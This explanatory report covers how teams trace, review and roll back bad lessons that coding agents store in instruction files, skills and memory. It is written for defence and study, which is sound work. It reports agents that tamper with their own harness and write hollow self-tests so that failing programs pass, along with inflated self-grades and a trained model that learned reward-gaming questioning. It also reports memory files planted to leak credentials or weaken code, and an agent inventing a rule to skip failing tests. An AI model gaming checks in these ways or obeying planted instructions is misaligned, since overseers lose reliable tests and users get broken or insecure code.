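The order of these repairs matters too. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) withdraws all the affected items before repairing any, and puts each repaired item back only when the repaired items it depends on are available. In the shop, the agent would lose access to all six lessons at once, and the skill for urgent fixes would return after the release skill. The developer should then test the returned lessons together, since Shang and colleagues point out that two skills that are harmless alone can give conflicting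 advice.

The agent can also rewrite the derived lessons without using the bad one. After a deletion, *Forget the Lineage* has the same model summarise each affected session again from the remaining sources and memories. This could work for lesson 15. It is less promising for the release skill, because the transcript of that session shows the agent publishing a release without the payment tests, and a new summary would probably describe the same steps. *Forgetting Without Restarting* avoids this by returning to a checkpoint from before the bad item entered and rerunning the later steps. The result should be closer to what the agent would have learned without the mistake. For coding work, though, this requires restoring the code and outside services to their state at the time.

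### What git needs to find the descendants

A plain `git revert` of lesson 0 deletes one file and leaves its six descendants unchanged. Git reports no conflict, because the derived lessons are in separate files. If the team had kept all its lessons in one file, Git might have reported a conflict if a later edit had changed the same line, but not if the agent had added a new rule further down.

Git's commit graph can't separate the six commits from the other 34, because all 40 descend from the commit that added lesson 0. Nothing else in the history separates them either, because git doesn't record what the agent read.

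Searching the folder for "payment tests" doesn't solve the problem. The search finds lesson 9, which is wrong, and lesson 37, which is right. It misses lesson 22, which is about refunds, and both skills that leave out the payment tests, because the phrase doesn't appear in them.

The team could store the missing information in git. Whenever the agent writes a lesson, the harness would add a line to the lesson's file with the IDs of the lessons the agent had opened in that session. A short script could then use these lines to trace all six descendants of lesson 0. The IDs should be permanent names, since commit hashes can change. The line should be in the file because, unlike a commit trailer, it survives a squash. The harness should write it, because an agent asked to name its own sources may forget one or name one it never opened.

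Without such a line, a developer can reconstruct some of the links by searching session transcripts for the names of the lesson files. If the mistake is found two months later, this works only if the team has kept the transcripts. Otherwise the developer can restore the old folder, keep the 40 later lessons on a separate branch, and read each one before bringing it back. This takes longer than checking six lessons, but it uses only ordinary git commands and doesn't depend on a complete log.

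## Whether review and automatic checks stop bad lessons before they are merged

A team can avoid the slow work of tracing everything derived from a bad lesson by rejecting the lesson before it reaches the main branch. Lessons in tracked files can go through pull requests, as code changes do. But this helps only if a reviewer or an automatic test can recognise a bad lesson.

### Sending lessons through a pull request

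On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS assigns people or teams to paths in a repository. The online shop could name two senior developers as owners of AGENTS.md and the skills folder, and protect the main branch with rules that block direct pushes and require an owner's approval. The agent would commit a proposed lesson to its own branch and open a pull request. GitHub would ask the owners for a review, and nobody could merge the lesson until one of them approved it.

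Review works best if each lesson has its own pull request. An owner reviewing a refund fix with a new rule attached may study the fix and skim the rule. The agent also needs its own account, without the right to bypass branch protection, because the protection may not apply to an administrator's account. The person who told the agent to write the rule shouldn't be the one who approves it.

The protected paths should include the tests, the configuration of the automatic checks and the CODEOWNERS file. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit that found agents tampering with their own harness during self-improvement runs. They argue that a component that proposes or judges updates must not be able to quietly weaken the checks that authorise those updates.

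Branch protection also has limits. Any session that runs on the agent's branch loads a lesson while it is still waiting for approval, and notes in a home directory never reach a pull request.

Few research systems learn from anything like a code review. Of the 108 methods in the survey, 99 use the results of running code as evidence for an update, and five use human judgements.

### Why a prose rule is harder to review than code

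If the agent breaks the refund calculation, a test may fail on the pull request, and the reviewer can run the code to see why. But if the agent adds the rule "Skip the payment tests; they fail at random" to AGENTS.md, every test passes on that pull request. Later pull requests pass more often than before because the agent runs fewer tests. The damage eventually appears in a different change that doesn't touch AGENTS.md.

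The diff shows the reviewer one added line but not whether the claim is true, how a model will interpret it or which future tasks it will affect, so the reviewer has to judge all three.

A team can make review easier by asking that the pull request description give the evidence for the lesson, when it applies, and an observation that would show it to be wrong. For the shop's rule, the evidence would be the connection errors from a single test run, and the observation would come from a second run with the server up, which takes minutes. But the agent writes the description from its own understanding of what happened, as it does with Lore's commit messages.

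### Lessons from failures that never happened

That understanding can be wrong even when the records are clear. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models read records of a simple board game and choose which of four guards to add to the harness. One guard, against "special-rule violations", corresponded to an illegal castling move, which the game never produced unless the researchers inserted one by hand.

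When the games included an inserted illegal move, the models added the guard in all 60 runs. They never added it when every move was legal and the games had no noticeable pattern. In a third set, every move was legal but some games happened to repeat a square. The models added the guard in 15 of those 60 runs and cited the repeated moves as violations, although each was recorded as legal. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15.

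The invented failures depended on three conditions: the instructions described the games as failing, nothing indicated that the list of rules was complete, and the pattern resembled a rule from real board games. When any one of these was removed, the model invented no failures in 60 or more runs. A team can avoid the first condition by asking the agent whether anything in a session justifies a lesson, instead of asking what the lesson is.

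The 15 cases were one-off proposals. To see which ones would last, the researchers ran a loop of four rounds in which the harness kept every accepted guard, and compared three acceptance rules:

- The first rule accepted any change that didn't lower the score. On games with only legal moves, the needless guard was in the harness in 11 of 60 runs by the end.
- A stricter rule required the score to rise. On games that also contained real failures, the guard still got in twice, because a model proposed it together with fixes that did help.
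- The last rule credited a guard only if the model cited a recorded failure that the guard demonstrably prevented. The needless guard never got in, and the useful fixes did in all 60 runs.

Under the loosest rule, the guard entered at a rate q of about 0.05 per round. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of having it after k rounds would be

1 − (1 − q)^k

which is 19 per cent after four rounds and 64 per cent after 20. The second figure is probably too high, because two of the five models produced ten of the 11 entries and new entries slowed after the second round. The guards also persisted by design, since the loop never removed anything. In a separate test, simply asking the model to look again led it to remove the guard 88 per cent of the time, so a regular second look at accepted lessons may be worth its small cost.

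The needless guard did no harm in this toy game beyond making the harness larger. The shop's mistake is similar in that an agent that sees tests fail has a familiar explanation available, which may not fit. Random test failures are common in software, just as castling is a familiar rule in board games. But the shop's tests did fail, and skipping them does stop the failures, so even the strictest of the three rules could have let that lesson in. That rule checks that a failure occurred and that the change suppresses it, but not what caused it.

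### Agents that approve their own lessons

An agent can test its own lessons, and it can write tests faster than anyone can review them. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried this with programs that play Atari games in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. Over ten rounds, an agent rewrote both the program and its tests, while the researchers measured the program's real score without showing it to the agent.

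In the game Pong, the programs from six of seven models finished with −21, the worst possible score, even though they got 83 to 100 per cent on the agents' own tests.

The researchers then compared ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The table shows the final score in Breakout, another Atari game, averaged over six models. A human reference player scores 30.5, and random play scores 1.7.

| Check on each change | Average score |
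|---|---|
| None | 9.1 |
| The agent may only make its tests stricter | 7.3 |
| The agent's tests must tell its program from a trivial one | 6.1 |
| The change must pass the agent's own tests (five models) | 9.6 |
| Outside audit, with the scores shown to the agent | 15.4 |
| Outside audit, with only "accept" or "reject" shown | 21.5 |

The outside audit is a fixed set of games that the agent can't see or edit. If a new version scores clearly worse than the current one, the system keeps the current program and its tests. All six models did better with this audit than with no check, though each result is an average of only three runs, and some varied widely. None of the checks based on the agent's own tests made a clear difference. Showing the agent its audit scores seems to have removed part of the benefit, perhaps because the agent began to aim for those scores.

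There is also a mathematical reason why an agent's own evidence may not be enough. Let α be the share of good changes that a check rejects and β the share of bad changes that it accepts. If the check sees only what the agent sees, then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of the evidence when the change is good and when it is bad, and TV is the total variation distance between them. Suppose the shop's agent keeps only the line "payment tests failed". It would record the same line whether the tests were unreliable or the server was down, so the distance is close to 0 and the two error rates add up to at least about 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. Reasoning more carefully about that line can't lower that sum, but starting the server and rerunning the tests can, because it produces new evidence.

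*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that grade their own answers, store the grades and reuse the answers later. Let U be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r the agent's grade, and V the grade from another checker, such as a second model. The agent's bias is b = r − U and the checker's error is ν = V − U. The checker is useful only if V follows U closely and ν has little correlation with b.

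Suppose an agent gives a wrong database query a grade of 0.9. A second model that also finds the query convincing might give it 0.8 and so confirm the mistake. Running the query on known data would expose the mistake. In the stores studied, grades from stronger models, or from models of a different family, were more accurate but still shared too much of the original bias to correct it.

On BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries, an agent got 52.4 per cent right without memory, 54.0 per cent with self-graded memory, and 56.9 per cent with a method that lowered suspicious grades. Self-graded memory therefore added 1.6 points and lowering suspicious grades added another 2.9, so inflated grades seem to have reduced accuracy by more than self-graded memory raised it. This is one benchmark, and it didn't involve editing a repository.

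Poor self-checks also occur outside the laboratory, as on EvoMap, a network where agents share what they have learned. A study cited by Zhou and colleagues found that more than 84 per cent of the network's approved items had passed its quality checks with tests that tested nothing.

### Misleading instruction files

A reviewer also has to consider that someone may have written a bad rule on purpose. Two studies planted harmful guidance in instruction files, and their results seem to disagree.

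In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote mild and insistent versions of memory files that presented leaving out defensive checks as good engineering. They gave 36 C and C++ tasks to Claude Code with one model and to the open-source coding agent OpenCode with two others, with and without the files, and tested whether each result was secure. The share of secure results rose in four of the six comparisons, and the changes ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points with no consistent pattern.

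Each agent did each task only once per condition, and the researchers calculate that a shift of fewer than six tasks could be chance. Six of 36 tasks is 17 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point drop. A task-by-task comparison doesn't reveal an effect either. In 30 of 204 pairs, only one of the two results was secure, and in 15 of those 30 it was the one written with the malicious file.

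The agents differed more in what they told the developer. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages, and in one case it explained that it had followed the file's instruction not to add extra checks. OpenCode rarely named the file there, even when the model had identified it as an attack in its reasoning. Recognising the attack didn't reliably protect the code. Of the 18 sessions in which the model identified the attack in its reasoning, three produced less secure code than the run without the file, and two produced more secure code.

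In *Bad Memory* (2026), Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex in an invented user's workspace. They planted instructions to leak credentials, use tools without permission or favour a particular brand. Outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite its own trusted files. But instructions already in those files could change what the agent did in that session and in later ones, although success varied a lot with the model and the goal.

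The different measures probably explain much of the contrast. Gadgil and colleagues counted whether the agent performed a specific action that it would otherwise hardly ever perform, so even a few cases are noticeable. A general preference for fewer checks is harder to detect, because it has to produce a vulnerability that one particular test can catch, and agents already write vulnerable code without any such file. In the experiments on written rules described earlier, rules that named a new command or path also changed behaviour much more than general prose did, which fits this explanation. The models and tasks differed as well, so the comparison can't isolate one cause.

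A reviewer therefore can't treat passing tests, or a final message that doesn't mention the instruction file, as evidence that the file had no influence. In the C and C++ study, between 80 and 92 per cent of the results passed the functional tests, whether or not the malicious file was present. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend reviewing instruction files like code and running security tests on agents' patches.

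### How much review people still do

Human review can stop a bad lesson only if someone has time to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent, so AI replaced some human review.

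The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed about the same. Pull requests that revert earlier work grew 1.4-fold per developer, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, so reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the total. This is good evidence against a large increase in changes that break quickly and visibly, but weak evidence about quality in general, because somebody has to notice a problem before reverting it, and fewer people were looking. Developers also often repair a bad change with a new commit instead of a revert.

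Revert rates are even less informative about lessons. A wrong rule in AGENTS.md can cause bad changes for months, and the team may revert those changes without finding the rule. If someone does find it, they will probably just delete the line, which doesn't count as a revert.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed, because people still review most pull requests but write far fewer comments per line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without traceable AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with it. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of their early 2024 level for pull requests without traceable AI use, and to 36 per cent for those with it.

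However, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50 per cent to about 12 per cent by February 2026, close to the human rate of 14 per cent. The analysis averages over repositories, so a few very busy projects can't dominate it, but review may be thinnest in those projects. In projects that merge without review, agents' changes to tests were the most likely to skip it, at 69 per cent compared with 25 per cent for bug fixes. This is worrying if tests decide which lessons the agent keeps.

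*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that about two thirds of the pull requests people made together with AI came from contributors who didn't own any of the code. Most were closed without an explicit review, and those from people with little ownership were approved faster than those from core members. Requiring an owner to approve changes to AGENTS.md may help by preventing this pattern in the one file where a mistake affects everybody's agent.

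AI review is a poor substitute because a reviewing model may be convinced by the same wrong explanation as the agent. Zhou and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1,030 agent runs in which 170 patches passed their functional tests but left out protections, fixed a problem inadequately or added vulnerabilities. Neither the tests nor AI review reliably caught these flaws.

### Testing a lesson on other tasks

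A more independent check is to run the agent on held-out tasks, which played no part in producing the lesson. Tank and Nama describe two systems that do this, GRASP and RSEA. Both systems can be compared with the outside audit from the Atari experiment and the strictest rule from the board game.

| Check | A change gets in if | What can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP | the skill stays within a set limit of regressions on held-out tasks | A lesson that no held-out task triggers |
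| RSEA | the held-out score doesn't drop | A lesson that breaks some tasks and fixes as many others |
| Outside audit | the hidden score isn't clearly worse | A series of small losses, each within the tolerance |
| Cited failure | it prevents a failure that really occurred | A lesson that suppresses a symptom |

GRASP's limit on regressions protects tasks that the agent could already do, even when a skill improves the average. But tasks can also go from pass to fail by chance. Suppose the shop tests each skill on 50 tasks, once with it and once without, and rejects the skill if more than two tasks go from pass to fail. If the agent normally solves each task 95 per cent of the time, the test would reject a skill with no effect about four times in ten. Repeating the runs reduces such errors, but the basic test already takes 100 runs, or 50 if the team can reuse results from earlier runs without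 the skill. Five repetitions of the full test take 500.

The choice of tasks matters more than their number, since the shop's rule would show up only on tasks that involve payments. Even on those tasks, the agent may write correct code and pass, so the test also has to check whether the agent ran the payment tests.

Testing each skill on a few prompts didn't prevent regressions in Tank and Nama's study, which used three skill libraries. The first came from a tool that ran the agent on test prompts with and without each skill and kept only the skills that helped. Over all the comparisons, this library gained 192 tasks and lost 104. The second came from a tool that only checked whether the files had the right structure, and it gained 177 and lost 116. The third, whose tool had the model criticise its own draft, gained 184 and lost 104. The study wasn't designed to rank the tools, and the differences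 between libraries may be chance.

### Matching the check to the lesson

No team can afford 100 runs and a senior reviewer for every note. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the strictness of a check should depend on how much an update can affect. A fact about one repository can get in easily if the agent rechecks it before use, while a change to a tool or the harness may need integration tests, held-out tasks and a way back. They also give a formula that shows when an expensive test pays off. If an update costs C_evolve to produce and check, and C_use each time the agent uses it, the average cost over N uses is

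C_evolve / N + C_use

If a run costs one dollar, testing a skill with 100 runs costs 100 dollars. That adds 20 cents per use if the agent uses the skill 500 times, but 50 dollars per use if it uses the skill twice. Most lessons may be closer to the second case, since agents in EvoMap never reused 98 per cent of the shared items.

The shop could therefore let the agent keep a note about where the invoice templates are, with a link to the file, and delete the note if the file moves. A skill for publishing releases would need an owner's approval and a few runs that check whether the agent performs each step. A new line in AGENTS.md loads in every session for the whole team, so it should have an owner who wasn't involved in the original task, a check of the session records, and a targeted test. If these requirements are too strict, useful lessons wait in a queue while agents repeat the mistakes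 those lessons would have prevented.

A lesson with narrow reach can still do harm. If the shop kept its wrong rule in an instruction file that loads only for the payments folder, the rule would affect few tasks, but mistakes in those tasks cost customers money. The rule would also remove the tests most likely to reveal the mistake. Any lesson that has the agent skip a test, ignore a warning or ask for less approval should get the strict review, however narrow it is.

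## Restoring the whole working setup: environment, harness and model

Some bad lessons will get past review, and a team may not revert them until weeks later, when the agent's setup has usually changed too. If the online shop's developer checks out the commit from before the wrong rule about payment tests, git restores the code and AGENTS.md exactly. But the agent may now run in a newer harness, call a newer model and install newer versions of the shop's libraries. Any of these changes can affect what the agent does, so it can behave differently in May than it did in March on the same commit.

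### What a replay has to fix

A replay repeats an earlier task under conditions as close as possible to the original ones. These conditions include the project's lock file, which lists the exact version of every library the project uses, and the container image, which packages the operating system, programs and libraries that the task needs. The image's digest is a hash of its contents. The conditions also include tool servers and sampling settings. Tool servers are separate programs that give the agent extra tools, such as a search of the company's issue tracker. Sampling settings, such as the temperature, control how randomly the model chooses its words.

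| Part of the setup | What to fix | What git does | Can the team keep its own copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction files, project skills | Commit | Stores them | Yes |
| Notes outside the repository | Copy of the memory folder | Nothing, unless the team adds the copy | Yes for local files, often not for a vendor's service |
| Libraries | Lock file | Stores the list, names the libraries | Yes, by saving the packages |
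| Operating system and programs | Image digest | Names the image | Yes, by saving the image |
| Harness | Exact version and settings | Stores project settings, names the version | Usually, but not the parts that run on the vendor's servers |
| Tool servers | Version and configuration | Stores the configuration, names the server | Only if the team runs the server |
| Model | Dated version and sampling settings | Stores the settings, names the version | Only if the weights are public |
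| External services | Recorded responses or a local substitute | Can store the recordings | No, only an imitation |

When git records only the name of something a task used, replaying the task requires that someone still has it. An image label such as `python:3.11` can later point to a newer image, while a digest always refers to the same one. But a digest can't recover an image that the registry has deleted, and rebuilding the image from a recipe in the repository may install different software versions. A team that expects to replay old tasks should therefore save the image itself.

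### Replaying the environment in a container

Researchers who build benchmarks for coding agents have the same problem, because they need to run old versions of projects whose libraries have since changed. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,319 GitHub issues from 93 Python repositories, with a separate container image for each issue. To build each image, an agent reads the project's setup files, chooses a base image, installs the libraries and runs the tests until they pass. A second agent checks the result, and the system saves the container as an image. The paper cites an earlier benchmark whose environments took more than 200 hours to build by hand.

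If a project doesn't specify library versions, the installer picks the newest ones, which may not work with the old code. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with what they call a time machine, a package index that hides every version released after the commit. A team without a lock file could use this method to approximate an old environment, although its developers may not have had the newest versions available at the time installed.

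The next step is to run the project's tests before and after the real fix. Zhang and colleagues keep an issue only if at least one test goes from failing to passing and repeated runs give the same results. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) runs the tests three times. *GitBug-Java* (2024) runs them five times, all without internet access. It kept 228 bug fixes and discarded 100 whose tests were unstable or needed the network.

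Repeated runs catch tests that often fail at random but miss many that rarely do. If a test fails with probability p, the chance that k runs all agree is

pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

A test that fails one time in ten has a 73 per cent chance of looking stable over three runs and a 59 per cent chance over five.

Containers don't remove all the variation either. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports 34 problems with unstable tests in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Another problem's tests were unstable only on some machines, and a preliminary investigation suggested that unpinned libraries in the container were the cause. Hardware also matters, at least for tests that depend on timing. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for making code faster, refers to its images by digest and also fixes the processor core, memory limit and number of threads.

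A test can fail at random in one environment but not in another. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran tests that an earlier dataset had labelled unstable, and only 45.3 per cent showed any instability in the new environment. One plausible reason is that each test ran alone, which removed interference from other tests. Ten passes in a clean container would therefore be good evidence against the claim that the shop's payment tests fail at random, but the tests could still do so on a busy machine.

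The shop's tests also depend on external services. *GitBug-Actions* (2023) describes saving a container with every package already installed, so that later runs don't depend on those packages still being available online. This doesn't cover the payment tests, which need a test server. If the team replays the task without a network, it needs a local substitute for that server. Otherwise the tests will fail every time, and the agent may again conclude that they are unreliable.

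### How a harness update can undo a rollback

The container usually holds the project's environment, while the harness comes from elsewhere and changes independently. Two harnesses can produce different results even when the agent acts almost identically in both. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a password-recovery task where agents in a basic harness and in Claude Code ran nearly identical commands that printed about six megabytes of text. The basic harness added all of it to the conversation, which became too long for the model to accept, so the agent failed. Claude Code saved the full text to a file and gave the model only a short preview, and its agent passed.

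Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, measured how much successive versions of one harness differ. They tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source command-line agent, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per task. They used the same model throughout and ran it on their own server so that nobody could update it during the study.

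The first nine releases averaged about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest ones about 668,000, an increase of over 70 per cent. The share of tasks solved averaged 30.5 per cent and showed no significant trend. Newer releases started with a prompt about 8 per cent longer and took 18 per cent more turns. Because the harness resends the whole conversation every turn, the two increases compound.

Some releases probably did perform better than others, even though there was no trend. Individual releases solved between 23 and 39 per cent of the tasks, a spread of 16 percentage points. Two runs of the same task on the same release agreed 87.7 per cent of the time, and with that much variation, chance alone would typically spread 35 releases over about 10 points.

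A single update can also change how the agent works without affecting its score. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4 and also solved 26 per cent of tasks, but it used 52 per cent more tokens and made 10.6 tool calls per task instead of 7.3. Its changes included a rewrite of the search tools and a new format for tool results. All the changes passed the project's automatic tests, none of which measured how the agent behaved.

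Suppose the shop reverts its wrong rule on Monday, and on Tuesday the harness updates itself. If the new version stops tasks after fewer steps, the agent may finish without running the payment tests, just as it did under the wrong rule. The team would probably suspect a leftover note. An update could also make the agent run more tests, which would hide the effect of a note that really is left over. Ben Sghaier and colleagues didn't measure whether agents followed written rules, so their results don't show how often either would happen. But they report that most command-line agents update automatically or press users to upgrade, and new releases are frequent. During the study period, OpenAI's Codex averaged 12.4 releases a week and another harness, OpenCode, averaged 18, apparently counting preview versions.

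The shop can turn off automatic updates, record the harness version in a tracked file and have its install script read that file. An upgrade then becomes a commit that someone can review and revert. But an old version kept indefinitely will miss security fixes and may stop working with the provider's service.

Settings outside the harness's code need the same care. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), researchers raised the model's context window from 131,000 to 262,000 tokens partway through an experiment. The same harness solved 30.5 per cent of the development tasks before the change and 26.9 per cent after it. With 48 tasks run four times each, the difference could easily be chance. The researchers still used the new figure as the baseline for their final result. A team testing a rollback should likewise measure its baseline again after any change to the setup.

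### Models that retire or keep learning

A team can save an image and often an old harness, but it can't save a model that runs only on a provider's servers. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic notified developers that `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` would retire from its API on 30 November and recommended `claude-sonnet-5-5` as the replacement, according to its *Model deprecations*. Wang and colleagues name this version in their study of skill revisions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four agents in their sandbox. Requests to a retired model fail, so once it retires, nobody can repeat those runs through Anthropic's API, even with every skill file, task and setting intact. Other cloud services may retire the model on different dates.

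An error message at least alerts the team to a change. Undated model names can be worse for a replay, because a provider may point them to a newer version and the requests will still succeed.

In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic commits to preserving the weights of retired models. Anthropic could therefore bring a model back, but its customers can't, because they don't have the weights. A team using an open-weight model can keep the weights and run the model on its own hardware, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues did. This helps only if the agent was already using that model when it learned the bad lesson.

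A provider can also train a model on its customers' work while they use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor does this with its own coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version, turns their responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, and the new versions reach people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. A developer who tests a rollback in the morning and again in the evening may therefore be testing two different models.

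This training can also teach the model bad habits. Composer once learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalised it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and corrected the reward. A customer whose agent began asking more questions for this reason would have found no explanation in git.

Composer learns from many users at once. Zhou and colleagues found no product documented as learning this way from one user's repository. One reason is that such changes are hard to reverse. Another is that a single repository provides few examples, and those resemble one another. Training on them could also make the model forget other things or put one customer's private code into a model that others use. This may change, since Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations.

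If a bad lesson does end up in the weights, nobody can revert it the way git reverts a commit. After n rounds of training, the weights are

θₙ = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

where each Δ is the change made in one round. Suppose the model picks up a bad habit in round 2. Restoring θ₁ removes the habit, along with everything else the model learned in round 2 and in every later round. Subtracting only Δ₂ would be the equivalent of a git revert, but Δ₂ combines lessons from everyone whose work was in that round, with no separate part for the bad one. Training also calculated Δ₃ and all later changes for a model that already contained Δ₂, so the result would be a model that nobody has trained or tested. The provider could instead train the model further to remove the habit, but that is a new change and may have side effects of its own.

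### Testing whether the old behaviour is back

Because a team can rarely restore everything, it needs a test that still works when the harness or model has changed. Comparing today's agent with its own old record mixes the effect of the revert with the effects of every update since. It is better to run two agents now, on the same tasks, with the same harness, model and container:

- The restored agent uses the developer's actual setup after the revert, including the memory folder and personal skills.
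- The reference agent uses a clean copy of the project and only lessons that the team knows to be independent of the bad one.

Each run should start from a fresh copy of the setup, or the agent may save a note in one run and read it in the next. The team should also alternate between the two agents, so that a change at the provider affects both. In the shop, the tasks should involve payments, and the developer counts the runs in which the agent runs the payment tests. The rates in this table are invented.

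| Before the bad lesson | Reference agent now | Restored agent now | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | The old behaviour has returned on these tasks |
| 60% | 60% | 30% | Something derived from the lesson is still in the developer's setup |
| 60% | 30% | 30% | The harness, model or environment has changed |

The number of runs needed for each agent is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

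Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where there is none (two-sided), z₁ is 1.96. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, z₂ is 0.84. With rates of 60 and 30 per cent,

n = 2.80² × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.30² ≈ 39

so the shop needs about 40 independent runs for each agent, or 80 in total. To tell 60 per cent from 50, it would need about 385 for each.

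One successful replay is therefore weak evidence that the agent has been restored. An agent that still runs the payment tests only 30 per cent of the time will pass three replays in ten, and a fully restored agent with a rate of 60 per cent will fail four in ten. A single success only doubles the odds that the agent is the restored one rather than the one still at 30 per cent.

The agents may still behave differently even if a test finds no difference between them. If both agents run the payment tests in 24 of 40 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends about 21 percentage points either side of zero. Narrowing it to 10 points either side takes about 185 runs for each agent. Forty runs of one task also give less information than 40 runs spread over different payment tasks, because an agent tends to get the same result each time it repeats a task.

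*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) uses a similar design to compare three harnesses. It changes the harness while keeping the model and tasks fixed, and repeats runs with nothing changed to measure how much results differ by chance. The shop could measure this too by running its reference agent twice. On 45 hard tasks in the study, no harness had the highest pass rate with every model, so a team whose developers use different harnesses or models should test its rollback in each combination.

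If the reference agent no longer matches the old record, the team can look for the cause by swapping one part at a time, as Zhou and colleagues suggest for tracing where an agent's gains come from. It could first run the reference agent in the old harness with the current model. If the rate goes back to 60 per cent, the harness update is the likely cause. If it stays at 30, the team can try the old container image next. The team can test the old model this way only while the provider still offers it.

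## Systems that tie the agent's memory to repository commits

A replay can show that a withdrawn lesson still affects the agent, but the team still has to find where it remains. That search would be shorter if the agent's memory and the project's code shared a history. When a developer reverted a commit, the tools could also withdraw whatever the agent wrote to memory because of it.

The link between memory and commits has to work in both directions. Suppose the online shop's agent moves the payment tests to a new command, `make test-payments`, and writes a skill that uses it. If the team reverts the new command but leaves the skill, the agent will try to run a command that no longer exists. If the team instead reverts the skill because it was wrong, the commits the agent made while following it are still in the code, and someone has to find and check them. That search requires what Ding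 and colleagues call rollback traceability, which means that every action carries a reference to the records that justified it, so people can trace a bad record to a limited set of decisions to repair.

Among the works Ding and colleagues surveyed, none from before 2025 offers rollback, and 9.5 per cent of those from 2026 do. The 27 works they count in total include some that restore a stored fact, some that compensate for a half-finished task, and some that undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Keeping memory in git helps only with restoring facts. Restoring a checkpoint can cause new damage, because the agent may repeat a refund request in slightly different words and the payment service may then treat it as a new refund. Ding and colleagues cite work that avoids this by recording irreversible actions and replaying the recorded result instead of sending the request again.

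### What the AOEP-v0 pilot tested

Ding and colleagues also built a pilot test, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol (AOEP-v0), which scores how a system manages its memory rather than how well it answers questions. A test program sends the system one event at a time. In one episode, a user saves a billing value, a restart repeats the same write, a colleague proposes a different value, and the owner asks for deletion. At the end, the program sends neutral questions and infers from the answers what state the system has kept.

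One score counts the obligations a system meets, such as reporting current permissions, pointing out a conflict or logging a rollback, and the other counts the leaks it avoids. A combined score would overrate a system with no memory, because it can't leak anything.

The nine test patterns contained 15 obligations. A reference program that applies the protocol's own rules met all 15, and a system without memory met none. Three systems that stored the text of the events met seven each, although one retrieved recent events, one searched by similarity and one put everything in the prompt. A local installation of the mem0 memory layer met three. It reduces each event to short facts and so loses the fields that record who may do what and which entry replaces which.

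The protocol nearly guarantees this outcome, since it requires records that only the reference program was designed to keep. Ding and colleagues partly accept this objection. They haven't yet added the missing fields to an ordinary memory system and rerun the test, so they can't say whether such systems would still fail with those fields. The models that read the stored text in the main tests had at most eight billion parameters, and larger ones might infer more from it. The pilot checks only whether the system logged a rollback, not whether the agent's old behaviour returned, and none of the patterns involves editing code.

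If a team wants to know which commit a lesson came from, the pilot still supports storing the commit as a field when the agent writes the lesson, because a model reading the lesson later may have no way to identify it.

### Skills that describe code that has gone

*Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents update skills after the code changes. It used 105 official releases from 57 public repositories, with 1,158 skills written for the versions just before those releases. An agent received the old skills and the full patch for the release, and had to change the lines that were no longer true without touching the others. The median release made 92 lines of the old skills obsolete.

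Let G be the set of obsolete lines and R the set of old lines that the agent changed or deleted. The score for one release is

F₁ = 2|G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|)

and the macro F₁ is the average over all releases. Suppose 92 lines are obsolete and an agent changes 100, of which 67 are obsolete. Its score is 134/192, or about 70 per cent. It has left 25 false lines in place and altered 33 that were still true.

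The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.6, had a macro F₁ of 69.7 per cent, and the worst, MiniMax-M2.5, had 29.9. GPT-5.4 found 74.6 per cent of the obsolete lines on average, but only 55.7 per cent of its changes were needed. Most of MiniMax's changes were needed, but it found fewer than a quarter of the obsolete lines. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which skill files were affected raised the average score only from 32.8 to 45.0 per cent, so most of the difficulty lay in choosing the lines within each file.

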